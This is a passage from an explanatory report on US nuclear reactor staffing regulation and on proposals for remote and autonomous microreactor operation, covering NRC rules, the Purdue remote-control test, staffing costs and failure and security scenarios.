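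New York State opposed the GLRO class. It wanted these operators to hold licences and meet medical standards similar to those of other nuclear operators. The NRC replied that GLROs do hold a licence, although not an individual one, and that their mistakes should have little effect on safety at a plant that has passed the five tests. GLROs must still follow drug, alcohol and fitness-for-duty rules.

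The NRC's answer is convincing for the reactor's automatic response, which should work even if the operator collapses, but less complete for the operator's remaining duties. If the only GLRO on duty becomes ill during a release, the reactor may still cool itself, but someone else has to call the authorities and direct the workers. A good staffing plan could provide for this without the medical rules that apply to an RO, as long as it showed who takes over.

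Industry groups argued that the lighter system was still too burdensome. NEI saw little reduction in paperwork and questioned whether the change was worth the effort. The NRC replied that the system eliminated medical forms, applications and renewals, and estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using GLROs instead of individually licensed operators. Another commenter thought it excessive to require simulators for operators who had no safety functions, and wanted GLRO training moved into the general rules for plant staff. The NRC refused to move it because those rules do not require the agency to approve training programmes, and it considered approval necessary to license operators under uniform conditions.

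The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group that supports nuclear power, calls the new class a significant improvement for smaller or more autonomous plants in *Part 53*. It argues that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main source of cost for a small one. A $2 million saving matters more for a microreactor than for a large station, but the number of people on shift could matter far more than how the NRC licenses them.

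### An engineer who need not be on shift

Part 53 does not require a shift technical advisor. Instead, operators must be able to get help from someone who knows the plant and has either a bachelor's degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science, or a Professional Engineer's licence.

The engineer can be off site. The NRC revised its guidance to explain that reviewers should measure how long an off-site engineer takes to answer a request for help, or how long an on-site engineer takes to reach the operators. NEI wanted the agency to accept remote help and drop the degree requirement, arguing that training introduced after Three Mile Island better prepared people to solve problems in a plant. The NRC kept the requirement, relying on a 1989 policy that people with technical degrees can use their deeper knowledge to work out the cause of an unfamiliar event.

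The 2026 rule settles part of the disagreement over NuScale's crew. It requires a plant to keep access to engineering knowledge but does not require Bley's independent observer.

One commenter wanted the rule to require a manager on every shift with authority over all operations. The NRC rejected this as too restrictive because plants may divide responsibility differently. The applicant still has to describe those responsibilities. A plant could have a shift manager or combine the job with other work, as NuScale's plan does.

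### Changing power without an operator

Part 53 normally requires a licensed operator to monitor plant conditions when anyone operates equipment that may affect reactor power. It drops that requirement during *load following*, when a plant automatically adjusts its output in response to outside signals as electricity demand changes.

In return, something or someone must be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) gives three options, any one of which is enough:

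- an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the reactor's main protection requires
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Suppose a reactor running at 60% power with one cooling pump out of service receives a grid request for full power. If the plant cannot safely exceed 70% without that pump, its control system must reject the extra demand. An operator does not have to approve each change, but a self-reliant plant still needs a GLRO to monitor its reactors continually.

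This is a reasonable use of automation because power changes are usually routine and a computer can quickly compare them with known limits. The refusal works only if the system has the right limits and accurate data on the equipment's condition. In the example, a false signal that the missing pump is running could lead the control system to accept the demand. The main protection system should still shut the reactor down before damage occurs, so it needs to be independent of that signal.

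The NRC distinguishes this from a person deciding to change power. One commenter described unlicensed staff choosing among ordinary operating modes, with the machinery carrying out the change. The agency said this might be allowed if those staff were not working the reactor's controls and a licensed operator was monitoring conditions whenever their actions could affect the nuclear reaction. A button labelled "half power" could therefore still count as a reactor control, depending on what pressing it does.

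### Risks the tests may miss

The NRC received 152 submissions with 915 separate comments on the draft of Part 53. Romney Duffey, who commented as an individual, asked how the NRC would decide whether a plant had enough independent safety systems when risk analysis has limited capabilities and its list of accident scenarios is incomplete. The NRC said it would judge each application separately.

That leaves the difficulty largely unresolved, because all five tests rely on the same list of accidents. If the designer has missed a kind of accident, as NuScale at first did with diluted coolant, the design can still pass all five. Defence in depth offers some protection against such gaps, particularly if one layer still works when another has a design error. But the NRC needs to examine whether the layers are independent, not just count them.

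Hybrid Power Technologies, another commenter, took nearly the opposite view. It thought the staffing rules were too concerned with operators and ignored the automation in future reactors. It wanted companies to certify their own operators under programmes based on industry standards. The NRC replied that the law requires uniform conditions for licensing operators. It also said that the key issue was whether the plant relied on an operator for safe operation, not how automated it was.

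New York State recognised that the new approach could allow smaller crews where other measures met the safety objectives. But it feared that a different staffing plan for every plant would make it harder for states and the public to understand what the NRC had approved. The NRC answered that plans would be public and similarly organised. Readers could then compare the approved crews, but they would learn much less if companies could withhold the task times and detailed test results that justify those crews, as NuScale did.

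The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry's safety claims, opposed exempting any nuclear power plant from protecting against the standard threat of radiological sabotage, and doubted that any reactor could meet the draft's conditions for an exemption. It also wanted the NRC to consider sabotage when deciding how large an area around a plant needs emergency planning. NEI argued that meeting the security rules should be enough to show that the plant's emergency plans covered the consequences of an attack. The NRC disagreed and said applicants would have to document an evaluation.

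The sabotage debate matters for small crews because the fourth staffing test covers credible human errors, not sabotage. A plant protected against a careless worker could still be vulnerable to someone who deliberately blocks its cooling path. The 2021 staff paper quoted a Sandia National Laboratories report that listed malicious human action among the ways a passive system can fail. A self-reliant plant therefore needs a separate security case, and staff it doesn't need for reactor control may still help notice or delay an attacker.

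### The old table after the July 2026 proposal

The staffing table still applies to most plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to overhaul those parts, following the presidential order of May 2025. The proposal is 553 pages long and combines 17 sets of changes, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

None of the major changes listed in the summary of the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* removes or rewrites the staffing table, but one could still affect it. New sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let companies propose criteria based on risk or performance as alternatives to "existing prescriptive requirements". A table that fixes the number of operators is prescriptive, so an applicant might try to use these sections instead of requesting a staffing exemption.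 The summary does not mention that use, and a developer would be unwise to plan on it without a clear answer from the NRC.

Even if the NRC allowed it, the applicant would still need good evidence that its crew met a suitable safety standard. The main gain would be procedural, because the applicant could make that case directly, without first showing the special circumstances needed for an exemption.

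The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards focused its review, published by the NRC, on five parts of the proposal. These included the alternative criteria but not operator staffing as a separate topic. The NRC held three public meetings in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, gave 29 December 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule.

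On that schedule, the old table remains in force in early December 2026. In May, the NRC proposed a separate set of rules, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), which may eventually give microreactor developers another choice.

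## How would a microreactor run itself?

Part 53 lets a company propose its own staffing, but a microreactor with nobody on site needs another way to get the operators' work done. Machines already do much of the routine work. It is much harder to build a machine that can detect an unexpected fault, diagnose its cause and choose a sensible response.

### Automatic, remote and autonomous operation

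NRC staff defined autonomy in the NRC's *Micro-Reactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2024), a paper to the Commissioners that also has the number SECY-24-0008. They borrowed their definition from human-factors research. An **autonomous system** does its job without a human operator, and it also:

- performs well for long periods under significant uncertainty
- keeps working with little or no communication
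- compensates for failures without outside help

The paper's enclosure, the NRC's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Factory-Fabricated Micro-Reactors*, covers **remote operation**, in which a company's staff run reactors from a central location. Unlike an autonomous reactor, which is meant to run without people, a remotely operated one can still depend on them. A company could combine the two by having remote staff monitor an autonomous reactor.

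**Automation** only means that a machine does a task without continuous input from an operator. Cruise control, for example, holds a car's speed, but the driver has to take over if a tyre bursts. Existing reactors can likewise match their output to demand automatically, but a person has to step in when a system behaves abnormally, according to Ramuhalli and Cetiner (2019) in *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. These reactors don't meet the NRC's definition of autonomy, which requires the plant to compensate for failures itself.

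| Situation | Automatic control with a crew on site | Remote operation | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand rises | The controller raises power | The controller or a distant operator raises power | The plant raises power |
| A temperature sensor drifts | The controller may follow the wrong reading until the crew notices | A distant operator has to notice | The plant detects the drift and uses other readings |
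| The outside link fails | The crew carries on | The plant needs a safe response of its own | The plant carries on |

NRC staff also pointed out that autonomy need not involve complicated software. A very simple reactor might achieve it through physics and robust passive systems. This argument is convincing for safety, but Ramuhalli and Cetiner say an autonomous plant must also keep meeting demand. A reactor that shuts down and cools itself after every disturbance may be safe without people, but its customers have no power until someone restarts it.

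### Physical feedback

The first layer of a self-running reactor is the fuel's own response to heat. As uranium fuel gets hotter, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. A simplified equation shows the effect:

ρ = ρ_c + α(T − T₀)

Here ρ is *reactivity*, which is zero when the chain reaction is steady, positive when it is growing and negative when it is shrinking. The control rods contribute ρ_c, T is the core temperature, and T₀ is the temperature at which the reactor is steady when ρ_c is zero. The coefficient α is negative in a well-designed core.

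If the control rods stay still, the reactor can only settle at T₀, the temperature at which its reactivity is zero. When the plant draws less heat, the core warms above T₀, reactivity becomes negative, and power falls until it matches the heat leaving the core. Suppose reactivity falls by 0.003% for each degree Celsius of warming (α = −0.003% per °C). If the rods then add 0.15% of reactivity, the core settles 50 degrees hotter and its power does not keep rising.

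Ramuhalli and Cetiner thought that many microreactor designs would change slowly and largely control themselves in this way. An autonomous controller would then mainly have to keep the plant from drifting into a condition that could become unsafe. But feedback also raises power when something cools the core too much, and it does not remove decay heat.

### Control rods and drums

The second layer sets the plant's target power. Some microreactors adjust their power with control rods, and others use *drums*, which are cylinders around the core with neutron-absorbing material on one side. Turning that side towards the core lowers the power.

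An ordinary controller is fast enough for this job because a small share of the neutrons appear seconds after the fission that produces them. For a small increase in reactivity, the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7 is roughly:

τ ≈ (1 − r) / (0.08 × r) seconds

Here r is the added reactivity in dollars, the unit Lu used for the diluted coolant problem. An addition of 0.1 dollars gives about 110 seconds, and 0.5 dollars gives about 12 seconds. A controller that acts once a second can easily manage the smaller change. Designers still need to limit how fast the rods or drums can move, because the time available shrinks quickly as r approaches 1.

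### Protection and heat removal

A separate **protection system** overrides the normal controls and shuts the reactor down if power, temperature or another reading passes a fixed limit. Ramuhalli and Cetiner recommended isolating any autonomous controller from this system, so that a mistake in the controller's more complicated software could not prevent a necessary shutdown, though it could still cause one that wasn't needed.

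Decay heat then has to leave the core. In the earlier 5 MW example, it was only 50 kW after an hour. Designs differ in how they remove it. Westinghouse's eVinci uses heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end. Radiant's Kaleidos uses helium gas as its normal coolant. Ramuhalli and Cetiner noted that some microreactor concepts also include safety systems that need active control, so small size alone does not guarantee that decay heat can be removed without machinery.

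### The supervisory layer

The top layer would do most of what a crew does by judgement. It would collect measurements, estimate the plant's condition, predict what is coming, choose an action and pass it to the ordinary controls. Any condition it aimed for would have to be safe, reachable in time and able to meet the expected demand.

Oak Ridge planned part of such a system for its Transformational Challenge Reactor. Ordinary controls would make continuous adjustments, and a program above them would handle changes in operating mode, such as going from hot standby to full power. The engineers also defined a further level for more complex decisions but left it out of the project.

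The middle program was a **finite state automaton**, which is a list of conditions the plant can be in and events that move it from one to another. The model had three groups of control rods, each of which could receive the commands stop, insert or withdraw. This structure let the engineers try to prove two properties mathematically:

- **Non-blocking** means that the program can always still reach an intended end point, so it never gets stuck.
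- **Controllability** means that events the program cannot prevent lead only to conditions it has been designed to handle.

For example, suppose a rod can jam while the program is withdrawing it, but the program has no response to a jam. The controllability proof fails, and the designers have to add a response, such as stopping and inserting the other groups. The proof is a much stronger check than running a few scenarios, but it covers only the events in the model, so it could have succeeded if the designers had never thought of a jammed rod.

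The supervisor also needs data on the plant's condition. Microreactor cores are small, with little room for sensors, and often hotter than 550°C, which makes sensors wear out sooner. A heat-pipe reactor would probably need data on failed pipes and strain in the hot metal as well as the usual temperature readings. Engineers can estimate some missing readings from others, but in 2019 Ramuhalli and Cetiner knew of no nuclear power plant that used such "virtual sensors".

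### What happens when the power line fails

Suppose a 5 MW microreactor supplies a remote mine, and a storm brings down its only power line. The generator now has no load, so the turbine's controls cut off the steam or hot gas to keep the turbine from spinning too fast. This also closes the usual route out for almost all the reactor's heat.

If the core and the material around it absorb 10 megajoules for each degree of warming, they heat up by half a degree per second at first. After a minute they are at most 30 degrees hotter. With the coefficient used above, this warming subtracts up to 0.09% of reactivity, and power is already falling. Meanwhile the control drums turn to reduce power to the small amount the plant itself needs. If a temperature still passes its limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down and the decay heat leaves passively.

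No one has had to act so far. At a plant with a crew, operators would now confirm that the reactor is stable, find out why the load disappeared and send someone to inspect the electrical equipment. Then they would decide whether to wait at low power, shut down fully or restart.

| Layer | Response to the lost line | What people do today | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical feedback | Power falls as the core warms | Nothing at the time | Proven principle, but each new core needs its own measurements |
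| Rods or drums | Power drops to a low level | Watch, and take over if the controls misbehave | Proven for normal operation |
| Protection system | Shuts down the reactor at a fixed limit | Check that it worked, and act by hand if it did not | Proven |
| Passive heat removal | Carries away decay heat | Check temperatures and equipment | Proven principle, but each design needs its own tests |
| Supervisor | Finds the cause and chooses what to do next | Nearly all of this | Research |

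A second kind of fault, in which one drum sticks while the others keep turning, makes the supervisor's job harder. The working drums may compensate so well that power reaches the right level, and a controller that checks only power will detect no problem. But the plant is now less able to reduce power. A supervisor would have to notice that the drum had not moved as commanded, then decide whether the reactor could safely keep running until someone repaired it.

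Such upsets may also be more common at a microreactor than at a large plant. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expected frequent changes in demand to work the moving parts harder and cause more abnormal conditions. They added that machine errors become more likely and potentially more serious as a plant becomes more autonomous, and that people may have fewer chances to correct them.

### The Purdue test

In 2026 researchers remotely and automatically adjusted the power of a working reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The main account is Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026). The laboratory called the result a first. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) claims only that it was the first in the United States.

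| Feature | Details |
|---|---|
| Reactor | PUR-1, a research reactor that opened in 1962 and has had all-digital controls since 2019 |
| Maximum power | 12 kW of heat under the licence in force in 2020 |
| Distance | About 2,100 km in a straight line from Idaho Falls |
| Connected sites | Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia |
| Controllers | A conventional digital control loop, then a reinforcement learning model |
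| Equipment moved | An auxiliary control rod |
| Final authority | The reactor's own safety system |

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions score best. In this test, the model ran within software that simulates the reactor's physics. The researchers used the model to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady.

Nobody at Purdue moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments, but a licensed operator would normally have to be at the controls because PUR-1 has an NRC licence. In its announcement, the laboratory did not give the power level during the test or identify who was standing by.

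The auxiliary rod appears to be part of a test rig in the reactor pool that Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. A motor moves a sealed plastic container of indium foils, which slightly changes the number of neutrons in the core. Measurements leave the reactor's main control system through a one-way connection. The rig has its own controls, and outside commands go only to the rig. A bad command could therefore move the auxiliary rod but not the three rods that control the reactor.

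The remote system controlled one weak rod, while the reactor's normal equipment remained available to correct it. This was a sensible way to do the experiment, but it limits what the result can show about autonomy.

### How the digital twin works

The test relied on a **digital twin**, a computer model that is kept up to date with measurements from the real plant and can send commands or advice back. Purdue's twin has to complete each cycle in less than one second. Its most detailed simulations take 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow, so the team uses faster approximations while the reactor is running. In separate tests, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 0.39 seconds on average, leaving about 0.6 seconds for the calculations and any command sent back.

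The twin can use several kinds of controller. The simplest moves the rod according to the difference between the measured and desired power. Another predicts how the reactor will respond over a short period and selects the best rod movement within limits on power, reactivity and rate of change. Theos and colleagues tested both with bursts of missing data.

When data go missing, a *Kalman filter* estimates the reactor's condition. In normal running, it corrects each prediction with a new measurement:

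new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The factor K depends on how much weight the filter should give the measurement. If no measurement arrives, the filter uses the prediction alone. This can work for a short gap, but errors build up without measurements to correct them, so it cannot replace working sensors for long.

The same calculation can reveal faults, because a large difference between prediction and measurement suggests that something is wrong. One example in the paper uses a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, which would produce about three false alarms a minute at one check per second. The team can raise the threshold or count alarms over time to separate brief changes from lasting faults. An unattended plant would need such filtering to avoid constant shutdowns, but too much would delay the response to a real fault.

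PUR-1 is also a poor test of the lower layers. An hour after shutdown, even following a year at 12 kW, its decay heat would be only about 120 watts, so heat removal is hardly a challenge. No one has reported using the remote system to start the reactor or diagnose a broken component. PUR-1 supplies no electrical load, so it can't test the response to losing one.

Miscalibrated instruments are another problem. According to *Purdue University Reactor Number One*, an online encyclopedia article, instrument calibration errors caused PUR-1 to exceed its 12 kW limit several times between October 2019 and September 2020. An automatic controller using the same instruments would also have held the reactor at the wrong power. To catch such an error, a supervisor needs an independent measurement, such as how fast the reactor is heating its pool.

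### Other laboratory work

Purdue finished its digital twin in 2023. In one study using it, a machine learning program predicted, with 99% accuracy, changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor was producing power, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). Such predictions are useful for spotting trouble early, but predicting a reading is easier than deciding how to respond to it. Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University also demonstrated a reactor's digital twin in 2023, as Nuclear News reported in *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026).

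Some researchers are working on the supervisory layer. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning supervisor for a proposed salt-cooled reactor. The supervisor adjusts power and schedules pump maintenance, so it can account for worn equipment in running the plant. This is closer to a crew's work than holding power steady, but the reactor was a simplified computer model. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) reports that Lauren Fortier, a former naval officer, is doing doctoral research on remote operation and autonomous control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

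Theos and colleagues reviewed the wider field of nuclear digital twins and found that most were still concepts, incomplete systems or tests without a reactor. Only a few had been tried on operating reactors. The supervisory layer therefore has much less evidence behind it than the controls and protection systems it would direct.

### What developers propose

Microreactor developers have proposed much more than the Purdue test demonstrated. Some told NRC staff before 2024 that they wanted to use licensed operators only for start-up. NEI speculated in 2019 that some microreactors could be fully autonomous except during initial start-up, testing and fuel movement. It later expected the first designs to respond automatically to grid demand, probably without AI.

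| Proposal | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Automatic response to demand | Existing plants already have suitable controls, and the Purdue team made small automatic adjustments |
| Control from a distance | The Purdue team moved an auxiliary rod from about 2,100 km away |
| No licensed operators after start-up | The Purdue test and the laboratory simulations did not try this |

NEI's later forecast is more believable because it mostly extends technology that already works. The earlier one needs a plant that can also deal with faults and wear, and although software can schedule repairs, a person or machine still has to make them. NRC staff cited a 1960 Oak Ridge study which found that an unattended water-cooled reactor would need safety systems reliable enough to run without regular maintenance.

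A developer's claim of "autonomous operation" is hard to judge without a list of the tasks involved. Westinghouse and Radiant, for example, would need different fault detection because their cooling systems differ. Sandia National Laboratories found in 2020 that developers had not clearly defined how much they would automate or which decisions people would still make. A useful filing would go through events such as the loss of a power line and identify who or what acts at each step.

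### The reactors that started in 2026

Several small test reactors in the United States reached *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in 2026 under a Department of Energy (DOE) programme. The third was Deployable Energy's Unity at Idaho National Laboratory (Patel, 2026, *Deployable Energy's Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL*). Aalo Atomics' test reactor followed at the same laboratory (Patel, 2026, *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL*). By 6 August, Oklo had started the fifth, an isotope test reactor in Texas (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*).

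The reported results do not show that any of these reactors ran without operators present. It would be surprising if one had, because engineers use a first start-up to compare a new core with their predictions, and even NEI's most ambitious forecast included operators for it. DOE rather than the NRC authorised these reactors, so their staffing would not show what the NRC would accept at a commercial plant.

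A reactor can reach criticality at very low power, with almost no heat to remove and no generator attached, so reaching it tests little of what a self-running plant has to do. A reactor that supplies electricity would allow a more realistic test, including a sudden loss of load. Antares Nuclear is developing one, the Mark-1, but DOE was still reviewing it in late October, according to *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1* (Patel, 2026).

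## What must be settled before a reactor can run with nobody on site?

For decades, Canada has allowed the SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor to run overnight with nobody beside it, while someone elsewhere monitors it and responds to alarms. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited designed the reactor, which makes about 20 kW of heat in a pool of water. Several universities have used one to teach students and analyse samples.

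Canada could accept this because very little can go wrong quickly. Water circulates through the core without pumps. The design also limits the spare reactivity to about 0.4%, or roughly half a dollar. If the control rod were withdrawn, power could at first grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 12 seconds, but the warming water would stop the rise even if nobody put the rod back.

SLOWPOKE-2 reactors have run unattended since the 1970s, but their staff come back in the morning. A 5 MW microreactor makes 250 times as much heat as a SLOWPOKE-2. Even an hour after shutdown, its decay heat is two and a half times what a SLOWPOKE-2 makes at full power. A SLOWPOKE-2 also generates no electricity, so no town loses power when it stops. A developer who wants to leave a reactor unattended for months at an Arctic mine needs much better evidence than the SLOWPOKE-2's record.

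### What removing the crew would save

Cost is the main reason to run a reactor with nobody on site. In *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors* (2024), Naranjo de Candido, Al Rashdan and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Idaho National Laboratory compared four ways of staffing a microreactor. They expected a company to move through the four models in order as it gained experience. They had few details of real microreactors, so they used the 250 or so sensors of MIT's 6 MW research reactor as a stand-in.

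| Model | People based on site | Full-time employees per reactor | Staff cost per year | Automation and data cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First units | Operators, maintenance workers, armed guards | 22 | $3.93 million | – | $3.93 million |
| 2. No guards | Operators, maintenance workers | 12 | $2.14 million | – | $2.14 million |
| 3. Automated equipment checks | Operators | 5 | $0.89 million | $0.16 million | $1.05 million |
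| 4. Fully remote | Nobody | 0.1, all off site | $0.02 million | $0.36 million | $0.38 million |

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, because of shifts, training and leave, so developers want to remove even the last operator. The researchers cite a target of fewer than 1.5 employees per megawatt of electricity, including maintenance and security. A reactor that produces 6 MW of heat might generate 2 MW of electricity, which would allow it fewer than three employees, too few to fill one round-the-clock post.

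If that reactor ran at full power all year, the costs in the table would add about $122 per megawatt-hour under the second model and $22 under the fourth, a $100 difference that would matter to most customers.

The study's main figure is a saving of 82% from the second model to the fourth. It holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. Tripling the price of the control equipment reduces it to 61%, and lowering the assumed cost of an employee to $100,000 a year reduces it to 69%. But the largest single saving, $1.79 million a year, comes earlier, from removing the guards. It accounts for about half the difference between the first model and the last. The researchers assumed that removing the guards would be acceptable and left the security analysis to others.

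The 0.1 employees are also far from the whole workforce:

| Job | Who does it in the fully remote model | Counted in the 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine power changes and sensor checks | Instruments and software | No person needed |
| Watching unusual readings | Off-site monitors | Yes |
| Restarting the reactor or preparing it for shipment | Travelling operators | Yes |
| Repairs | Travelling maintenance workers | No |
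| Responding to intruders | Police or another outside force | No |
| Engineering, training, purchasing and management | Off-site staff | No |

Only the work in the first row disappears. The rest moves elsewhere, and some of it may grow because supporting more instruments takes more engineers.

The study also suggests that the technical problem is easier than some developers' talk of autonomy implies. Unusual events take up less than 1% of a reactor's operating time, so automating the response to them would save very little, and the researchers would leave them to people. Their plan requires software for routine work and a protection system that can shut the reactor down safely on its own. The reactor doesn't have to diagnose an unusual fault and keep running, provided the customer can accept an outage until someone arrives.

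### When the link to the site fails

In the fully remote model, the monitor can send only one command, which fully inserts the shutdown system, though the monitor could in principle also adjust the signal that sets the plant's power output. The main protection system has no outside connection, so losing the link removes a backup, but the plant still shuts itself down if a reading passes its limit.

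The designer must still decide what the reactor does when nobody can see it:

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody has to trust an unwatched reactor | A brief network fault cuts off the customer |
| Run for a fixed period, then shut down | Allows time for repairs | The designer has to justify the period |
| Keep running | The customer keeps its power | A fault that the plant misses can continue unseen |

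Naranjo de Candido and colleagues lean towards the second answer, though they do not propose a number of hours. That answer seems the right default for a first plant. The period should depend on the slowest fault that the plant's own protection might miss, and on how much harm an outage would do. A mine can perhaps start its diesel generators, but an Arctic town in a January storm may lose its data link while it needs the reactor's heat. The town's reactor therefore needs either a second link by another route or good evidence that it can run alone for longer.

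In *Opportunities and Challenges for Remote Microreactor Operations*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, Stevens, Oncken and colleagues (2023) found that existing communications equipment was probably good enough. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters for an ordinary change in power, but an emergency shutdown command should travel faster, so they suggested that a plant might need separate channels for control, safety and monitoring. They also asked whether a passively safe reactor needs a remote emergency shutdown at all. It probably does at first, because the passive systems will be new and a stop button costs little to add.

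Wrong data are harder to notice than missing data, as with the partial display failures that worried the Advisory Committee. Stevens and colleagues want the system to check that each message came from the right sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Those checks cannot catch a faulty sensor, because its false readings still come from the right sender and arrive unaltered. To detect sensor faults, they propose comparing readings with a digital twin's predictions.

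According to Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, the monitor steps in when a value is outside its acceptable range and the equipment on site has failed to detect this. But that equipment also processes the readings and sends on the useful ones. If its software wrongly classifies a reading as unimportant, the monitor may never see it.

*Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories report for the NRC, gives a good way to find this sort of problem. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have a different level of automation. In the fully remote model, a person chooses the action, but machines do most of the gathering and analysis. Sending the person some raw readings by a separate path would make them a more independent check.

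### What an attacker could do

Keeping the protection system off the network rules out the worst attack, in which someone disables the shutdown remotely. An attacker could still target the two signals that can enter the site. A false demand signal could make the reactor raise and lower its power repeatedly, and the heating and cooling would wear out components. It could also make the plant produce too little power for a hospital that depends on it. Equipment on site can reduce this risk by rejecting changes that are too fast or too frequent, whoever appears to have sent them.

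A false shutdown command does no damage to the reactor, but recovery is slow. In the fully remote model, nobody can restart a reactor from a distance, so a licensed operator has to visit the site, reset the system by hand and start the reactor again. The study assumes that a restart takes two people eight hours, plus 16 hours of travel there and back.

If an attacker or a bad software update shut down a fleet of 20 reactors, one pair of operators would need 480 hours, or 60 eight-hour working days, to restart them all. Under the study's average staffing, a fleet of that size has only one travelling operator. The company could borrow people or let someone at each site do the work, but it would have to train them beforehand. A fleet that serves towns and hospitals needs a plan for a mass shutdown, even though every reactor in it is safe.

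### How many reactors can one person watch?

Naranjo de Candido and colleagues calculate that one person could monitor about 20 reactors. They assume that each reactor has 24 disturbances a year that need watching but do not shut it down, and that each disturbance lasts four hours, for a total of 96 hours a year. An employee works about 1,790 hours a year, so each reactor needs 0.054 employees, or roughly one employee for every 20 reactors.

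This is an average amount of work, not a crew size. One employee is on duty for only about a fifth of the year, so having a monitor present at all times takes five employees. On these assumptions, those five would have enough to do only with a fleet of nearly 100 reactors. The researchers acknowledge that their average applies only to a large enough fleet.

The correction barely changes the economics. Five monitors for 20 reactors would cost about $45,000 per reactor each year, compared with about $9,000 in the study. The total per reactor would rise from $0.38 million to about $0.42 million, and the saving would still be about 80%. With two monitors on every shift, the total would be about $0.46 million. A company therefore has little financial reason to assign each monitor as many reactors as one person can watch.

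Disturbances will also overlap. If they occur at random and each reactor needs watching 1.1% of the time, two or more reactors in a fleet of 20 would need watching at once for about 175 hours a year, and three or more for about 11 hours. One person might cope with these overlaps, since the reactors are meant to shut themselves down if a disturbance gets worse.

This calculation leaves out faults with a shared cause, which are the greater worry. Even if the microreactors in a fleet are hundreds of kilometres apart, they could share a design, software, network and monitoring centre. A winter storm could disturb every reactor in a region within an hour, and a factory defect might appear in all of them in the same month.

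The study did not test whether anyone could watch 20 reactors, and it calls for research on the question. NuScale's simulator tests are the closest evidence, but they used three people for twelve modules. A useful trial would give one or two people a simulated fleet to monitor, run it without incident for most of a shift, and then disturb eight reactors at once while the data from a ninth is stale.

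The NRC warns in its proposed microreactor rule that small staffs may also be more prone to groupthink, and suggests that people outside the work group could observe them by video. The suggestion concerns fitness for duty, meaning whether workers are sober, rested and reliable. Remote observation could also help with Bley's complaint about losing the independent adviser, since one adviser at a monitoring centre could serve a whole fleet.

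### Who is legally at the controls?

The old staffing rule requires a licensed person at the controls while a reactor operates, and it was not written with a control room in another state in mind. Stevens and colleagues noted in 2023 that the NRC had no regulations for remote operation. Part 53 now leaves the operator's location open, and the proposed microreactor rule, Part 57, would go further. NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, a summary of the proposal, says applicants could include features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation.

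A remote monitor who can only stop the reactor would probably still have to be at least a generally licensed reactor operator (GLRO), which is a modest burden. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues suggest that such a monitor might eventually need no licence, but the proposed rule makes that doubtful. The NRC explains that federal law requires it to license anyone who manipulates the controls, and that controls directly affect the reactor's power or reactivity. A button that inserts the shutdown system affects both.

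Power Magazine reports that Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a fleet, but legal permission would not show that the operator could do it well. Under the proposal, the company would have to support its staffing plan with human-factors analysis and get a licence amendment from the NRC before changing the plan. The agency could then ask for new evidence if the company wanted each person to monitor more of the fleet.

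### Fire, theft, repairs and emergencies

An operator who watches screens can move to another city, but the jobs that involve touching something cannot.

Plants have traditionally had a five-person fire brigade, and several potential applicants want a smaller one, according to NRC's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025). Keeping five people on site around the clock would take about 25 employees, more than the entire staff in the study's first model. If a site had no staff, its owner would have to show that the worst fire could burn out without disabling the cooling or releasing radioactive material, or arrange for local firefighters to come. Those firefighters would need training for the radiation hazards and a way to enter the site.

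Naranjo de Candido and colleagues point out that MIT's research reactor has no armed guards on site and relies on campus and city police. That is a precedent, but the police in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are close by. At any site, barriers must delay an intruder for longer than responders take to arrive. A door that holds for 40 minutes may be enough in a city but not at a mine three hours from the nearest police station.

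The proposed rule does tighten one requirement for empty sites. If a plant has nobody on site and uses uranium more highly enriched than the fuel in most of today's reactors, its owner would have to check the fuel inventory at least every six months instead of the usual twelve. A theft would show up in an inventory only afterwards, so the owner also needs cameras, seals or alarms that report at once.

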